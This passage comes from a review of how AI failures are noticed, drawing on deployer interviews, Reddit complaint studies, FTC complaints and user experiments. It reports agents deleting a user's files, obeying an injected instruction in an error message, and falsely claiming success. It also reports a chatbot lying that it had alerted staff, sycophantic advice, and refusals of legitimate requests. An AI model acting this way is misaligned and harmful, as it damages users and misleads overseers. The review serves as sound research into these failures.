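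The shop can test for this by giving the assistant the current policy directly and asking the same question many times. If the assistant stops giving the invented 60-day figure, the search was probably at fault, and if it doesn't, the model is a more likely cause. The customer can't run this test, and the developer could do so only if the shop sent it the right documents.

*Tools* are the other programs an agent uses, such as a calendar or a payment system. One person at IBM had built an agent that depended on another team's tool, which had a security flaw. The other team said fixing it was "not a priority for them", so the agent's builders had to work around it. Rabanser and colleagues test a subtler problem, in which a tool returns the same information in a different order or date format and the agent no longer handles it properly.

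*Permissions* determine what an agent can read and do. Thurner and colleagues interviewed a tester who found that a badly configured Microsoft Copilot gave access to every employee's salary. In such a case, the model can behave exactly as its developer intended, because the employer decided which files it could open. Pan and colleagues describe a team that gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it, but the agent could still get around the restrictions when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

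*Memory* lets an agent use what happened earlier. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) classifies faults in the code of agent software, 67 of which concern memory and the other information an agent works from. In one, a toolkit called CAMEL mishandled the times at which it saved memories, leaving the stored history inconsistent. An agent that relied on this history could mistake an old instruction for a new one. Memory can also fail when the code is correct. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines whether ordinary events, such as a server restarting, can break agents that otherwise run properly. If the shop's assistant kept its notes only in temporary storage, a restart during a complaint would erase them.

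Programmers also report problems with coding agents that researchers have hardly studied. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) sorts 547 reported problems and a set of research papers into 33 types of risk. Some types are common in the reports but rare in the papers, and others do not appear in the papers at all. Many people who report such problems are both users and deployers, which may be why the reports are so detailed.

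#### When the model changes

A deployer writes its instructions, tests and other software around the behaviour of a particular model, so a new version can be better on average and still break the product. One team told Pan and colleagues that it had to keep old models running alongside new ones because the new ones disrupted its agent's work. *Prompt Migration* (2025) follows the application Tursio through several versions of OpenAI's GPT models and shows how instructions that worked with one version can stop working with another.

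Developers also withdraw old models. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), four in five open-source applications that moved away from a retired model did so only after it had stopped working. Late moves were more common when the developer had given less notice. Developers know when a model will be shut down but may not know which products will stop working as a result.

#### When the product has to follow the rules of a trade

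A model's output can be reasonable in general but wrong for a particular workplace. A manager told Thurner and colleagues about a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious. A large encrypted transfer at night looks like data theft, and the model had no information showing that these transfers were routine and intentional.

What counts as a failure, and how serious it is, can also differ in regulated work. One person at IBM was building an agent to answer questions about credit cards, and said that a hallucination was not a silly mistake, because the answers described regulations and errors could cost customers a lot of money. Another worked on a banking agent and pointed out that its users may need to see a transaction number that a general privacy filter would hide. A model developer could test for either problem, but would first have to learn the bank's rules.

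Even the deployer may learn of a mistake late. The insurance system that Pan's team studied has no quick automatic test of whether the agent did its job, so the company finds out through financial losses or through delays in approving treatment, after the patient has already waited.

### What deployers may be missing

These studies contain relatively little about misuse, harm to people who are not customers, or causes inside the model, and the reasons appear to differ.

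#### Misuse

Deployers do notice misuse, at least when it threatens their own systems. Thurner and colleagues left attack techniques such as prompt injection off their list of risks, but their interviewees kept raising them. Those interviewees were security specialists, but ten of the 35 people at IBM also worried about attacks on, or damage to, the tools and data their agents use. At least four fifths of Gao's survey respondents considered both kinds of misuse very or extremely important.

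"Malicious use" may also cover different things in the interviews and the incident database. Gao's interviewees meant people stealing training data or tricking the software into producing harmful content. Many of the recorded cases involve deepfakes, which a company that builds a customer-service assistant is unlikely to encounter in its own product, so it is not overlooking a risk in that product when it doesn't mention them.

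Deployers give lower priority to testing for misuse, which looks more like noticing a problem and not acting on it. The studies mostly covered what people worried about and how they responded, so they offer little evidence on whether deployers report the misuse they find. Most of the large bounty programmes exclude ordinary jailbreaks, so a deployer that wanted to report one by a customer could not do so through them.

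#### Harm to people who are not customers

The IBM interviewees said little about job losses or the privacy of the people who use their agents, although Lee and colleagues cite a ten-country survey in which jobs and privacy were among the public's main concerns about AI. The leaks they feared were mostly of company records and customer data. They almost certainly knew about the wider concerns, because before the interview each had chosen three principles from a list of eight that included privacy, fairness and the wellbeing of people and society.

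Participants' views of their responsibilities seem to explain more than their awareness of risks does. Fifteen of the 35 described risks that they thought were another team's responsibility or outside their own job. One said "I'm the tech guy" and left regulatory questions to the organisation. Another knew that an agent might exploit its users' trust but had postponed work on this because it was "much longer along the road map".

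In other cases, deployers can see a fault that the people it harms cannot. Some security staff in Thurner's study noticed that a model treated emails in broken English as malicious. The sender of a genuine message may never learn why nobody replied, and so would not know to complain to the security team. But deployers who notice such an error may not recognise it as discrimination. A security chief in the same study said that a "technical system is not biased" unless somebody builds the bias in.

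Some deployers do look for these harms. One of Gao's interviewees, who was building speech recognition for children in rural areas, worked with local organisations to collect recordings of different accents. But those children were the product's intended users. Customer feedback, which deployers use less often than other checks, would be even less likely to include anyone outside that group.

#### Causes inside the model

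About half of the security staff blamed hallucinations on missing context rather than on the model. They had good examples, such as the nightly backups, but they were also describing the part of the system they could see. Thurner and colleagues warn that security experts who are not experts in language models may get the cause wrong. One engineer who used the models daily admitted not really knowing what the models did in the background.

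Interviewees said little about bias or model drift (the gradual loss of performance as conditions change), even though the researchers defined both terms for all of them. One engineer explained how a biased model might overlook rare attacks but saw no way to act on that risk. The engineer said "it's really not up to us", because the problem lay with the training data and the company that supplied the model.

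Deployers also get limited help from the companies that train the models. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, 87% agreed that understanding how a model works was a challenge, and poor documentation tied for the highest score among all the challenges. Some deployers trust the model's developer instead. One interviewee noted that many people choose Meta's models and said, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side."

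Failure to notice is therefore a likelier explanation here than it is for misuse, although interviews alone cannot confirm it. A better test would give deployers several broken products, some with a faulty model and others with a faulty search or a missing permission, and count how often they find the right cause.

Deployers notice when a model's behaviour changes because their products stop working. They then rewrite their instructions or go back to the old version. By then they have learned something about the new model that its developer might want to know, but none of the large bounty programmes would reward them for reporting that their instructions no longer work.

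## What users report about AI systems in use

Deployers often neglect customer feedback, but many users also complain in public, where researchers can read their complaints. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, searched 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 and identified 575,000 that appeared to describe harm from AI. By far the most common complaint is that a product does not work well, but users also describe harms that experts' lists leave out, such as grief when a company withdraws a chatbot.

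### Picking out and sorting the posts

Rowe and colleagues wrote instructions for recognising Reddit posts about AI harm and refined them on posts they had labelled by hand. They then used Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a Google language model, to apply the instructions to a sample of posts from all active subreddits (Reddit's individual forums). They kept the 1,000 subreddits with the highest share of posts about AI harm and searched 18 months of posts there, excluding comments and anything shorter than 50 words. The search identified one post in ten as being about AI harm. This rate does not apply to Reddit as a whole, because the researchers chose subreddits where such posts are common.

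To check the filter, two researchers read 50 posts that Gemini had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. The published scores imply that 35 of the accepted posts described an AI harm, a precision of 0.70, and that one of the rejected posts did too. Gemini therefore found 35 of the 36 relevant posts in the sample, a recall of 0.97.

Recall is probably lower for the whole collection than in the test, which used equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts. In the whole collection, Gemini rejected nine times as many posts as it accepted. If it was wrong about one in 50 of those 5.2 million rejected posts, it missed about 104,000 relevant ones, and recall was nearer 80%. That error rate is very rough, however, and the number of missed posts could be anywhere from a few thousand to half a million.

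A precision of 0.70 means that about 172,000 of the 575,000 posts don't describe an AI harm. Rowe and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to miss as few unusual complaints as possible, and they expected the next stage to remove the irrelevant posts. But that stage put only about 22,000 posts under "Other", so most of the irrelevant posts probably ended up in the harm categories.

The categories came from the posts themselves. Gemini reduced each post to a few short phrases, such as "sycophancy and excessive agreement", and merged similar phrases until 43,000 remained. It then grouped the 20,000 most common into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, so rare complaints had little chance of getting their own category. It then assigned each post to every category that clearly applied. In a test on 60 posts, 89% of its labels were right. The two researchers who checked the labels agreed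 with each other only 72% of the time before discussing their differences, so a lot of the posts must be hard to classify.

### What people complain about most

| Category | Share of posts | Largest subcategory (posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration and dissatisfaction | 45% | Minor annoyances (99,458) |
| Inaccuracy, including hallucination | 16% | Ignoring instructions (32,427) |
| Psychological distress | 14% | Anxiety about AI (40,959) |
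| Technical faults and outages | 14% | Bugs and crashes (37,746) |
| Platform rules and lack of redress | 14% | Blocking harmless content (24,513) |
| Privacy | 13% | Exposure of personal information (36,045) |
| Bias and unfairness | 12% | Treatment of gig workers (34,023) |
| Financial harm | 11% | Job losses (24,336) |
| Agents, vehicles and devices | 9% | Faulty smart devices and robots (23,241) |
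| Misleading content | 8% | Deepfakes (14,929) |
| Cybersecurity | 2% | Prompt injection and jailbreaks (3,493) |
| Copyright and creative work | 2% | Imitation of artists' styles (5,847) |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a post can belong to several categories. This overlap is part of the reason frustration ranks first, since someone whose files an AI agent has deleted is usually frustrated too. Rowe and colleagues regard many of the frustration posts as routine complaints that companies can address by improving their products.

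Nearly half the Reddit posts about bias concern the treatment of gig workers, such as delivery drivers whose pay and ratings depend on an app. One driver accepted an order at 2.45 pm, but the app gave 2.43 pm as the deadline for collecting it and then marked the driver down for lateness. Only 8% of these posts concern discrimination by race, sex, age or a similar characteristic. User reports of bias seldom describe the stereotypes and toxic output that developers list in their model cards.

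An earlier study, *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger share of complaints about inaccuracy. (This is a different Li from the one who studied incidents involving generative AI.) The study collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, written up to June 2025. A language model extracted the risks that people reported and sorted them by the seven qualities that NIST, the US standards institute, expects of a trustworthy AI system. The model's choice of category matched the researchers' for 87% of a test sample.

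Validity and reliability accounted for 58% of the reported risks. Accountability and transparency came next with 16%, followed by security and resilience with 9%, safety with 6%, fairness with 5%, privacy with 4% and explainability with 1%.

The gap between 58% and Rowe's 16% comes largely from differences in the categories. Li, Ma and colleagues gave each reported risk a single category and had no category for frustration, so a complaint that a chatbot was inconsistent or had misunderstood a request counted as a reliability problem. They also looked only at chatbots, while the later study includes delivery apps, hiring software and robot vacuum cleaners.

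Some of the labels in the earlier study are questionable. One user remarked that Gemini will eventually agree if you insist that eggs are a dairy product. The study presents this as a prompt injection attack, but it looks more like a chatbot being too agreeable. Claude had unusually many complaints under security and resilience, but they were mostly about service interruptions rather than hacking. Complaints about ChatGPT leaned towards safety and fairness, and those about Gemini towards privacy. These differences may reflect what people use each chatbot for, and they can't show which one fails more often without the number of conversations with each.

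In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked users directly about the most frustrating limitation of AI chatbots. Their survey, from late 2025, drew 388 responses, and 170 people answered this question. Hallucination came up in 22% of the answers, censorship in 15% and forgetting earlier parts of a conversation in 10%. Limits on use and slow responses came next. The researchers recruited mainly through Reddit, so these answers are not independent of the Reddit studies. About 80% of respondents used AI daily, and many worked in technology. Nobody checked whether a second person would have sorted the answers the same way.

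Even so, excluding general frustration, unreliable answers rank at or near the top in all three studies. Users and deployers therefore largely agree on the most common problem, though they care about it for different reasons.

Users differ more from developers' red teams over censorship, by which the survey's respondents mostly meant a chatbot refusing a legitimate request. Red teams usually look for the opposite error, a model that helps when it should refuse. A developer can count a refusal as a working safeguard, while a novelist who wanted help with a murder scene counts it as a fault. Awan and colleagues argue that companies face a direct trade-off between hallucination and censorship. That seems too strong, because a shop's chatbot could stop inventing returns policies without refusing more questions than it did before.

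### What users add to the experts' list, and what they leave out

Rowe and colleagues compared their Reddit categories with the 24 kinds of risk in the AI Risk Repository, a large collection of experts' classifications. Two of the researchers judged that the Reddit categories fully covered 13 of the 24, partly covered 8 and did not cover 3. The three were the concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Partial coverage usually meant the experts' category was broader. For example, the Reddit categories include cyberattacks but not weapons development.

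Some posts mentioned the missing subjects, but too few to form a category. The small number is weak evidence about what Reddit users care about, because people can notice a wrong answer while talking to a chatbot but can't tell from the conversation whether a few companies are gaining too much power.

"Fully covered" is also a generous description, because it requires only that a matching category exists, however few posts it contains. Political disinformation qualifies with 2,087 posts, or 0.4% of the total. Gemini, which named the categories, may well have learnt from published lists of AI risks during its training. If so, some of the overlap comes from Gemini rather than from the people who wrote the posts.

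Users added detail about some harms on the experts' lists and reported at least one kind that the lists did not include. The complaints about gig work added detail rather than a new kind of harm, because Rowe and colleagues match them with the experts' categories for unequal performance and worsening jobs. An expert might list unfair algorithms at work, but a driver can describe the impossible deadline and how it affected the driver's record.

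#### Work that AI creates

Posts about exaggerated claims for AI made up a steadily growing share of the collection. Many came from employees ordered to use AI by managers who didn't understand its limits. One wrote that "the higher-ups live in some kind of dream world". Others described combing through colleagues' poor AI output, which took more time than the AI had saved.

These employees use the system, and their employer is the deployer. Deployers treat staff checks as a safeguard, but some of those staff say they get no support or resources for checking. A manager who ordered the change has little reason to report this as a failure.

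#### Agents that act without permission

Complaints about AI agents rose steeply in early 2026, when more people began letting agents act on their computers. One agent deleted a user's entire home directory, the folder that holds a person's files, while the user was away. Another agent hit an error while installing software and followed an instruction hidden in the error message, which gave an attacker access to the computer.

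In other posts, agents reported success when they had failed. One user was told repeatedly that a system was "connected" and "fully set up", and discovered only by testing it that part of it did not exist. People who never ran such a test would not have known there was a failure to post about.

#### Grief over withdrawn models

About 8,500 posts, or 1.5% of the total, describe grief over losing an AI companion or over a change in its personality. Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent in any expert list they reviewed. More than half of these posts appeared in three subreddits, two about ChatGPT and one about Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters.

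The number of posts jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew an older model, GPT-4o. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after users protested. The number jumped again in February 2026, when OpenAI retired the model permanently. There were smaller rises when Character.AI restricted users under 18 in October 2025 and when it phased out older models the next spring.

Some people wrote as if someone had died. Others rejected that description, including one who said they did not want an "AI friend" and just missed the model's tone, which had made it feel safe to experiment. People reacted this way before the GPT-4o episode too. Li, Ma and colleagues' data, which end two months before GPT-5 appeared, include a user who compared an update to "watching a friend being slowly lobotomized".

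When a model change breaks a deployer's product, the deployer can rewrite its instructions, but a person who talked to the old model every evening has no comparable fix. Rowe and colleagues suggest that companies give notice, withdraw models gradually and let people keep their chat histories. Testing whether the new model is more accurate than the old one would not show a developer that users need these measures.

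### How quickly complaints appear

Rowe and colleagues say that the effects of these product changes appeared in their data within days, far sooner than in ordinary incident reports. Posts about grief did rise sharply in their weekly counts around the dates of the changes.

It is unclear whether the method would have flagged the problem quickly, because the researchers ran it in August 2026 on posts that were up to 19 months old. By then they could look up when each model had disappeared and match the dates to the peaks. The category for grief also came from the full 18 months of posts, so it would not have existed in this form in August 2025. OpenAI reversed its decision after the protests, so it had noticed them without this method.

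A fairer test would run the system every week on new posts only and measure what share of its warnings pointed to a real problem. It would also need to include harms with no obvious starting date. Posts about the burdens of AI at work, for example, increased gradually, so it is hard to say in which week a warning was due.

The whole analysis cost only about $3,500 in computing. The researchers suggest that developers use fast-growing complaints to choose what to red-team.

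### Fears and events

Half of the posts about psychological distress concern anxiety about AI itself, including fear of losing a career. Rowe and colleagues include hypothetical dangers when the writer clearly expresses distress, which is reasonable because a person who panics about the future is suffering now. Such a post is evidence that the writer is afraid, but not that the feared event has happened or will happen.

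The difference affects other categories as well. One person had used a chatbot as a therapist, regretted it, and deleted both the chats and the account, but was still "terrified" that the conversations would leak or that the police would see them. The post is in the subcategory for the exposure of personal information, although nothing in it suggests that either had happened. In another post, a programmer said that a coding agent had suddenly produced passwords and internal addresses from a stranger's project, a possible leak that the company could investigate. Fears of leaks are frequent among the 36,045 posts in the personal information subcategory, so the total is a poor measure of how many leaks occurred.

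Users' fears can still be useful to a developer. If many people believe that deleting a chat does not really delete it, the company needs to fix its deletion tool or explain it better. Rowe and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether a rise in anxiety also predicts later harm.

### Reports from people who never used the system

People affected by AI they did not choose to use also post on Reddit. Attackers targeted one person with a campaign of fake pornography, using an AI tool to alter old photographs and posting the results as replies. A patient whose clinic used AI to take notes worried about errors in the medical record but feared that refusing would annoy the doctors. A new employee learned at the end of the first day that AI had been analysing calls and watching the front desk, and resigned that evening.

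Affected users often have to guess what the system did. One job applicant blamed AI for a rejection that arrived in less than a minute, reasoning that no human could have read the application so fast. The inference is sensible, but a simple rule, such as a minimum number of years of experience, could have rejected the application just as quickly without AI.

This study can't establish what share of the reports came from non-users. More than 70% of the posts describe harm to the person posting, who may or may not have been using the system. Gemini labeled who was using the AI in each case, but this was its least accurate label. The researchers checked 12 of these labels and found only 8 correct.

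The subjects of the posts suggest that people who use AI directly write most of them. Deepfakes appear in only 2.6% of the posts, whereas malicious use, mostly deepfakes, made up about 40% of the generative AI incidents in the news-based databases. The figures are not strictly comparable because the two collections cover different systems, but people on chatbot forums mostly discuss their own chatbots. The press probably over-reports deepfakes, so their true share of AI failures may well lie between the two figures.

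### Complaints to companies and regulators

Users who want a remedy can complain to the company or to a regulator. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects consumer complaints in a database for law enforcement. According to Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, the FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in about a year, when the chatbot had roughly 700 million weekly users worldwide. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reports about 200 complaints involving major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The two sets probably overlap.

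These numbers are tiny compared with the likely scale of the problems. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% implies that about a million of those 700 million people show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Most of them live outside the United States, and a conversation about suicide is not in itself a failure. But if the chatbot responded badly to one in a thousand of these people, there would be about 1,000 bad responses a week, compared with 93 complaints of all kinds in a year.

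Many of the complaints concern ordinary consumer matters, such as subscriptions that are hard to cancel or paid plans with lower limits than advertised. Others describe physical or psychological harm. One person followed ChatGPT's advice on cleaning a washing machine and suffered burns. Another was receiving psychiatric treatment when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, and reported uncontrollable shaking and a change of medication. A ChatGPT user cleared the chatbot's memory, but it brought up the user's name and school again.

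A mother in Utah complained on behalf of her son, who was having delusions. She said ChatGPT was telling him that he should not take his medication and that his parents were dangerous. She could not find a telephone number for OpenAI. Affected people matter as witnesses in cases like this, where the user was unable to recognise the failure.

Other users tried to reach the company and failed. Li, Ma and colleagues found users who said the makers of Gemini, Claude and Mistral had not answered their feedback or support emails. In one complaint published by Gizmodo, ChatGPT had told a user with dangerously high blood pressure that it had alerted human staff and was contacting them every hour. It later said it had never contacted anyone. These people noticed a failure and tried to report it, so the lack of a report in a company's records would not mean they had missed it.

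Complaints are much better evidence of what happened to a person than of why it happened. Several complainants cite a "confession" in which ChatGPT said it was programmed to deceive people or to put the brand before its customers, but a chatbot can invent an explanation of its behavior as easily as it can invent a returns policy. Neither Gizmodo nor FedScoop could verify the complaints, which the authorities had anonymized. Some people blamed xAI for the actions of unrelated cryptocurrency services.

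The FTC does not respond to each complaint, but it uses complaints to decide what to investigate. Its spokesperson did not tell FedScoop whether complaints had led to an inquiry into any particular AI service. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported such an investigation in September 2026, but that alone does not show that consumers' complaints prompted it.

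Organisations can make a stronger case than individual users. 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* describes a joint complaint that almost two dozen consumer and digital rights groups sent the FTC about chatbots on Meta's and Character.AI's services that posed as licensed therapists. A group with staff can compare many bots and name the law the bots may be breaking, whereas one user might notice a single bot with a false licence.

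### Who is missing, and who did the counting

Reddit's users are younger, more often male, more often American and better educated than people in general. Rowe and colleagues expect their categories to under-represent harms to older people, women, people who do not speak English and marginalised communities. For example, a pensioner who loses money to a voice-cloning scam may tell a bank or a daughter but never write 50 words about it on a forum. Two other sources don't fill this gap. The survey by Awan and colleagues reached mostly technology enthusiasts, and the FTC's complaints come from Americans who knew where to file them.

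The choice of subreddits narrows the sample further. A forum for nurses or tenants might have a few important posts about AI among thousands on other subjects, but its low share of AI complaints would have kept it off the list of 1,000.

The largest study has five authors, all affiliated with Google, although Rowe was a student researcher there and is also affiliated with the University of Edinburgh. They used Google's model at every stage. The product changes they link to rising complaints came from other organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, and they removed product names from the posts they quote. Readers therefore cannot tell how Google's own products compare. Li, Ma and colleagues, by contrast, found that complaints about Google's Gemini were disproportionately about privacy.

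None of this shows that the authors favoured their employer, but they acknowledge that their position influenced what they examined closely. They focused on harms that better design could reduce and accept that labour economists or environmental scientists might have chosen others. They plan to publish their instructions to Gemini and summaries of all 575,000 posts, so that researchers without ties to an AI company can sort the same complaints again.

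## What users fail to notice: surveys and experiments

Complaints come only from people who realise that something has gone wrong. To learn what users miss, researchers need another way to know that a failure occurred, such as writing it into a scenario or measuring a result that users can only estimate. Such studies suggest that many people know chatbots make things up. People seem worse at judging advice that agrees with them, or at estimating how much time a tool has saved.

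### What 960 people thought could go wrong

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States in August 2025. They took 12 of the 14 failure modes from their earlier study of generative AI incidents and wrote two short scenarios for each, many adapted from reported cases. Nearly all the scenarios involved an invented chatbot called Waso.

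Each participant read one scenario. Half read only the beginning (for example, they were cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and had asked Waso for a recipe) and then named something that could go wrong. The other half also read what did go wrong (the recipe included a cereal containing nuts) and rated how likely something like this was to happen in real life. About 20 people saw each version of each scenario.

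Eight experts (five PhD students, two master's students and an assistant professor) checked which failure mode each scenario represented. For each scenario, four of them chose the failure modes that could explain it, then read the researchers' explanation and said whether they agreed. At least three of the four agreed in 21 of the 24 cases. The researchers moved two of the others to the category the experts preferred and settled the last one themselves. The expected answers therefore came mostly from the research team, and the experts confirmed that they were plausible.

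Li and colleagues give exact rates for two failure modes and describe four as rarely mentioned.

| Failure mode | Example from the scenarios | Mentioned when explaining an opinion of AI's abilities | Mentioned when asked what could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Waso cites a local law that does not exist | 15.3% | 26.7% |
| Poor or unsatisfactory output | Waso summarises an article as gibberish | 10.5% | 27.8% |
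| Problematic collection or use of data | Waso gives out a real person's address and phone number | Rarely | Rarely |
| Malicious use | A journalist uses Waso to invent a fatal train accident | Rarely | Rarely |
| Unclear limits of the model | A "robot lawyer" cites court cases that do not exist | Rarely | Rarely |
| Use the developer did not anticipate | A lecturer asks Waso whether students' essays are AI-written | Rarely | Rarely |

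The discussion of the results has no separate rates for the other six: poor training data, failures of common sense, faulty safety features, undisclosed use, careless use, and disputes over whether someone used AI at all.

The two most common answers describe faults visible in the output. Li and colleagues conclude that people notice what they experience directly and are often unaware of problems in how companies design and release a model. Some comments support this. One participant called AI "non biased and fact based", and 54.8% of people's explanations for their opinion of AI's abilities were entirely positive.

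But the rates probably understate what people know. Participants were asked for "something" that could go wrong, so most probably gave whatever came to mind first. Someone who answered that Waso might invent a fact may also know that companies train models on other people's work, but a scenario about finding fun places to visit gives them little reason to mention it. Participants also usually imagined themselves as the user, which the researchers acknowledge may have kept them from thinking of malicious use.

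A large majority of people who read the complete scenarios thought the failures were likely. Everyone who read about students handing in AI-written essays rated it very likely, while only one person said the same of the gibberish summary. Participants rated failures in how people use AI as the most likely, but those asked to come up with a failure themselves seldom mentioned them. For misuse, at least, part of the gap is that people recognise failures when they read about them but don't think of them unprompted.

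About 93% of participants used generative AI, and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey that the paper cites. Non-users mentioned data collection more often, and one objected that AI was built on "the theft of intellectual properties". A sample with more non-users would probably have shown greater awareness of problems with data collection.

Respondents to this survey did not have to catch a failure. A person can know that chatbots invent things and still believe an invented returns policy because it sounds like any other. Finding out how often that happens requires comparing people's judgements of actual answers or tools with an independent measure.

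### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter its user or agree too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone.

The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people talked to a model about a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

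A company that relied on these ratings would conclude that the sycophantic model was better. The user has little chance of correcting that impression, because she sees only the answer to her own version of the quarrel. If her brother described the same quarrel, the model might well agree with him, but she won't see that conversation. He is an affected person who may lose an apology without learning that a chatbot was involved.

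Some Reddit users do notice sycophancy and complain about it. The experiments also recorded people's intentions, which may differ from what they later did. The experiments are still strong evidence about how people rate answers, because the researchers controlled which kind of answer each person received.

### Conversations that users liked and sometimes regretted

Controlled experiments cannot show how often such conversations happen in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time. They used the company's privacy tool Clio, and a Claude model rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" for three dangers:

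- The user could come to believe something false, as when the chatbot confirms a delusion about being followed.
- The user could adopt a moral judgement that isn't really their own, as when the chatbot declares a partner "toxic".
- The user could act against their own values, for instance by sending a break-up message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

The severe form of the first danger appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, the second in 1 in 2,100 and the third in 1 in 6,000. At the first rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% on software development.

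These conversations could mislead someone, but evidence that they had was rarer. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because a user who regrets sending a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

To see how users felt, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down.

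| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs up, compared with the average |
|---|---|
| A moderate or severe danger of any of the three kinds | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made a judgement or taken an action against their own values | Lower |

The first row matters most to anyone who relies on ratings. Users approved of potentially harmful conversations more often than of conversations in general. This pattern held across subjects, so it isn't just due to programmers giving a thumbs down when code fails to run.

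The low and high ratings in the other two rows are weaker evidence than they look, because they result partly from how the researchers found the cases. The researchers identified actions against a user's values partly by expressions of regret, such as "you made me do stupid things", and a person who writes that is unlikely to give a thumbs up. They identified false beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users.

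The ratings have other limits. Anthropic notes that people who leave ratings may differ from other users and tend to rate unusually good or bad conversations. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more balanced answer. The Claude model's scores fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

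Rated conversations that posed these dangers also became more common during the year. As models improved, people may have left fewer ratings about simple mistakes, which would increase the share of everything else. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

People can also misjudge a tool when no flattery is involved. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, with AI use randomly allowed or barred for each task.

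Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut the time by 20%, but the time had actually increased by 19%.

The slowdown itself is uncertain because only 16 people took part. The blog post *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* gives METR's range as 2% to 39%. Even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving.

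METR repeated the trial with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced task time by 18% for programmers from the first trial and by 4% for newcomers. The ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers, so neither result rules out a slowdown. METR still thinks AI probably sped programmers up by late 2025.

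The true saving may be much larger, because programmers kept some of their work out of the study. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld tasks that they did not want to do without AI. A participant in the first trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* about also withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. If AI helps most with such tasks, the trials left out its largest time savings.

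The original slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, which are far more capable. The misjudgement is harder to dismiss, because a better model does not make it easier for a person to know how long a task would have taken without it. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, a far greater speedup than either trial measured. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest increase in the value of their work, possibly because they knew about the first trial. The survey and the trials covered different people and dates, so the comparison cannot show how far off today's estimates are.

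### Failures that show only in the totals

A programmer has only one completion time for each task. Researchers found the slowdown by comparing many tasks done with AI against many done without it. Some failures of AI systems show up only in such comparisons.

A team's records can show problems that its members don't notice in their own work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, describes data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more than before, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request (a batch of changes submitted for approval) had all grown several times faster than their output.

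Volume could explain some of this, since a developer who writes twice as much code will probably create more bugs. It less easily explains more incidents per pull request, although larger pull requests might. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes may have contributed. Still, a developer could truthfully report that AI had made the job faster while a colleague spent hours checking the result.

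Discrimination can be even harder to see from a single case. In a hypothetical example, 2,000 people apply for jobs through a screening program, half from group A and half from group B. The two groups are equally qualified, but the program gives people in group B slightly lower scores.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Invited to an interview | 300 | 200 |
| Rejected | 700 | 800 |
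| Complaints, if 1% of rejected applicants complain | 7 | 8 |

A rejected applicant from group B receives the same letter as every other rejected applicant. She may suspect bias, but if the program had treated her group like group A, it would still have rejected 700 of the 800 group B applicants it turned down. There is only a one in eight chance that she missed out on an interview because of bias, and she can't find out from the letter whether she did.

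Users can't learn much about differences between groups by asking around. Suppose an applicant compares the results of ten applicants from each of two groups. On average, three from group A and two from group B will have interviews, but in samples this small, group B will do at least as well as group A about 40% of the time by chance.

The totals are much clearer. If the program treated both groups alike, a gap of 100 interviews or more would occur by chance less than once in a million times. But a regulator who counted complaints would see seven from one group and eight from the other, and would have no reason to investigate.

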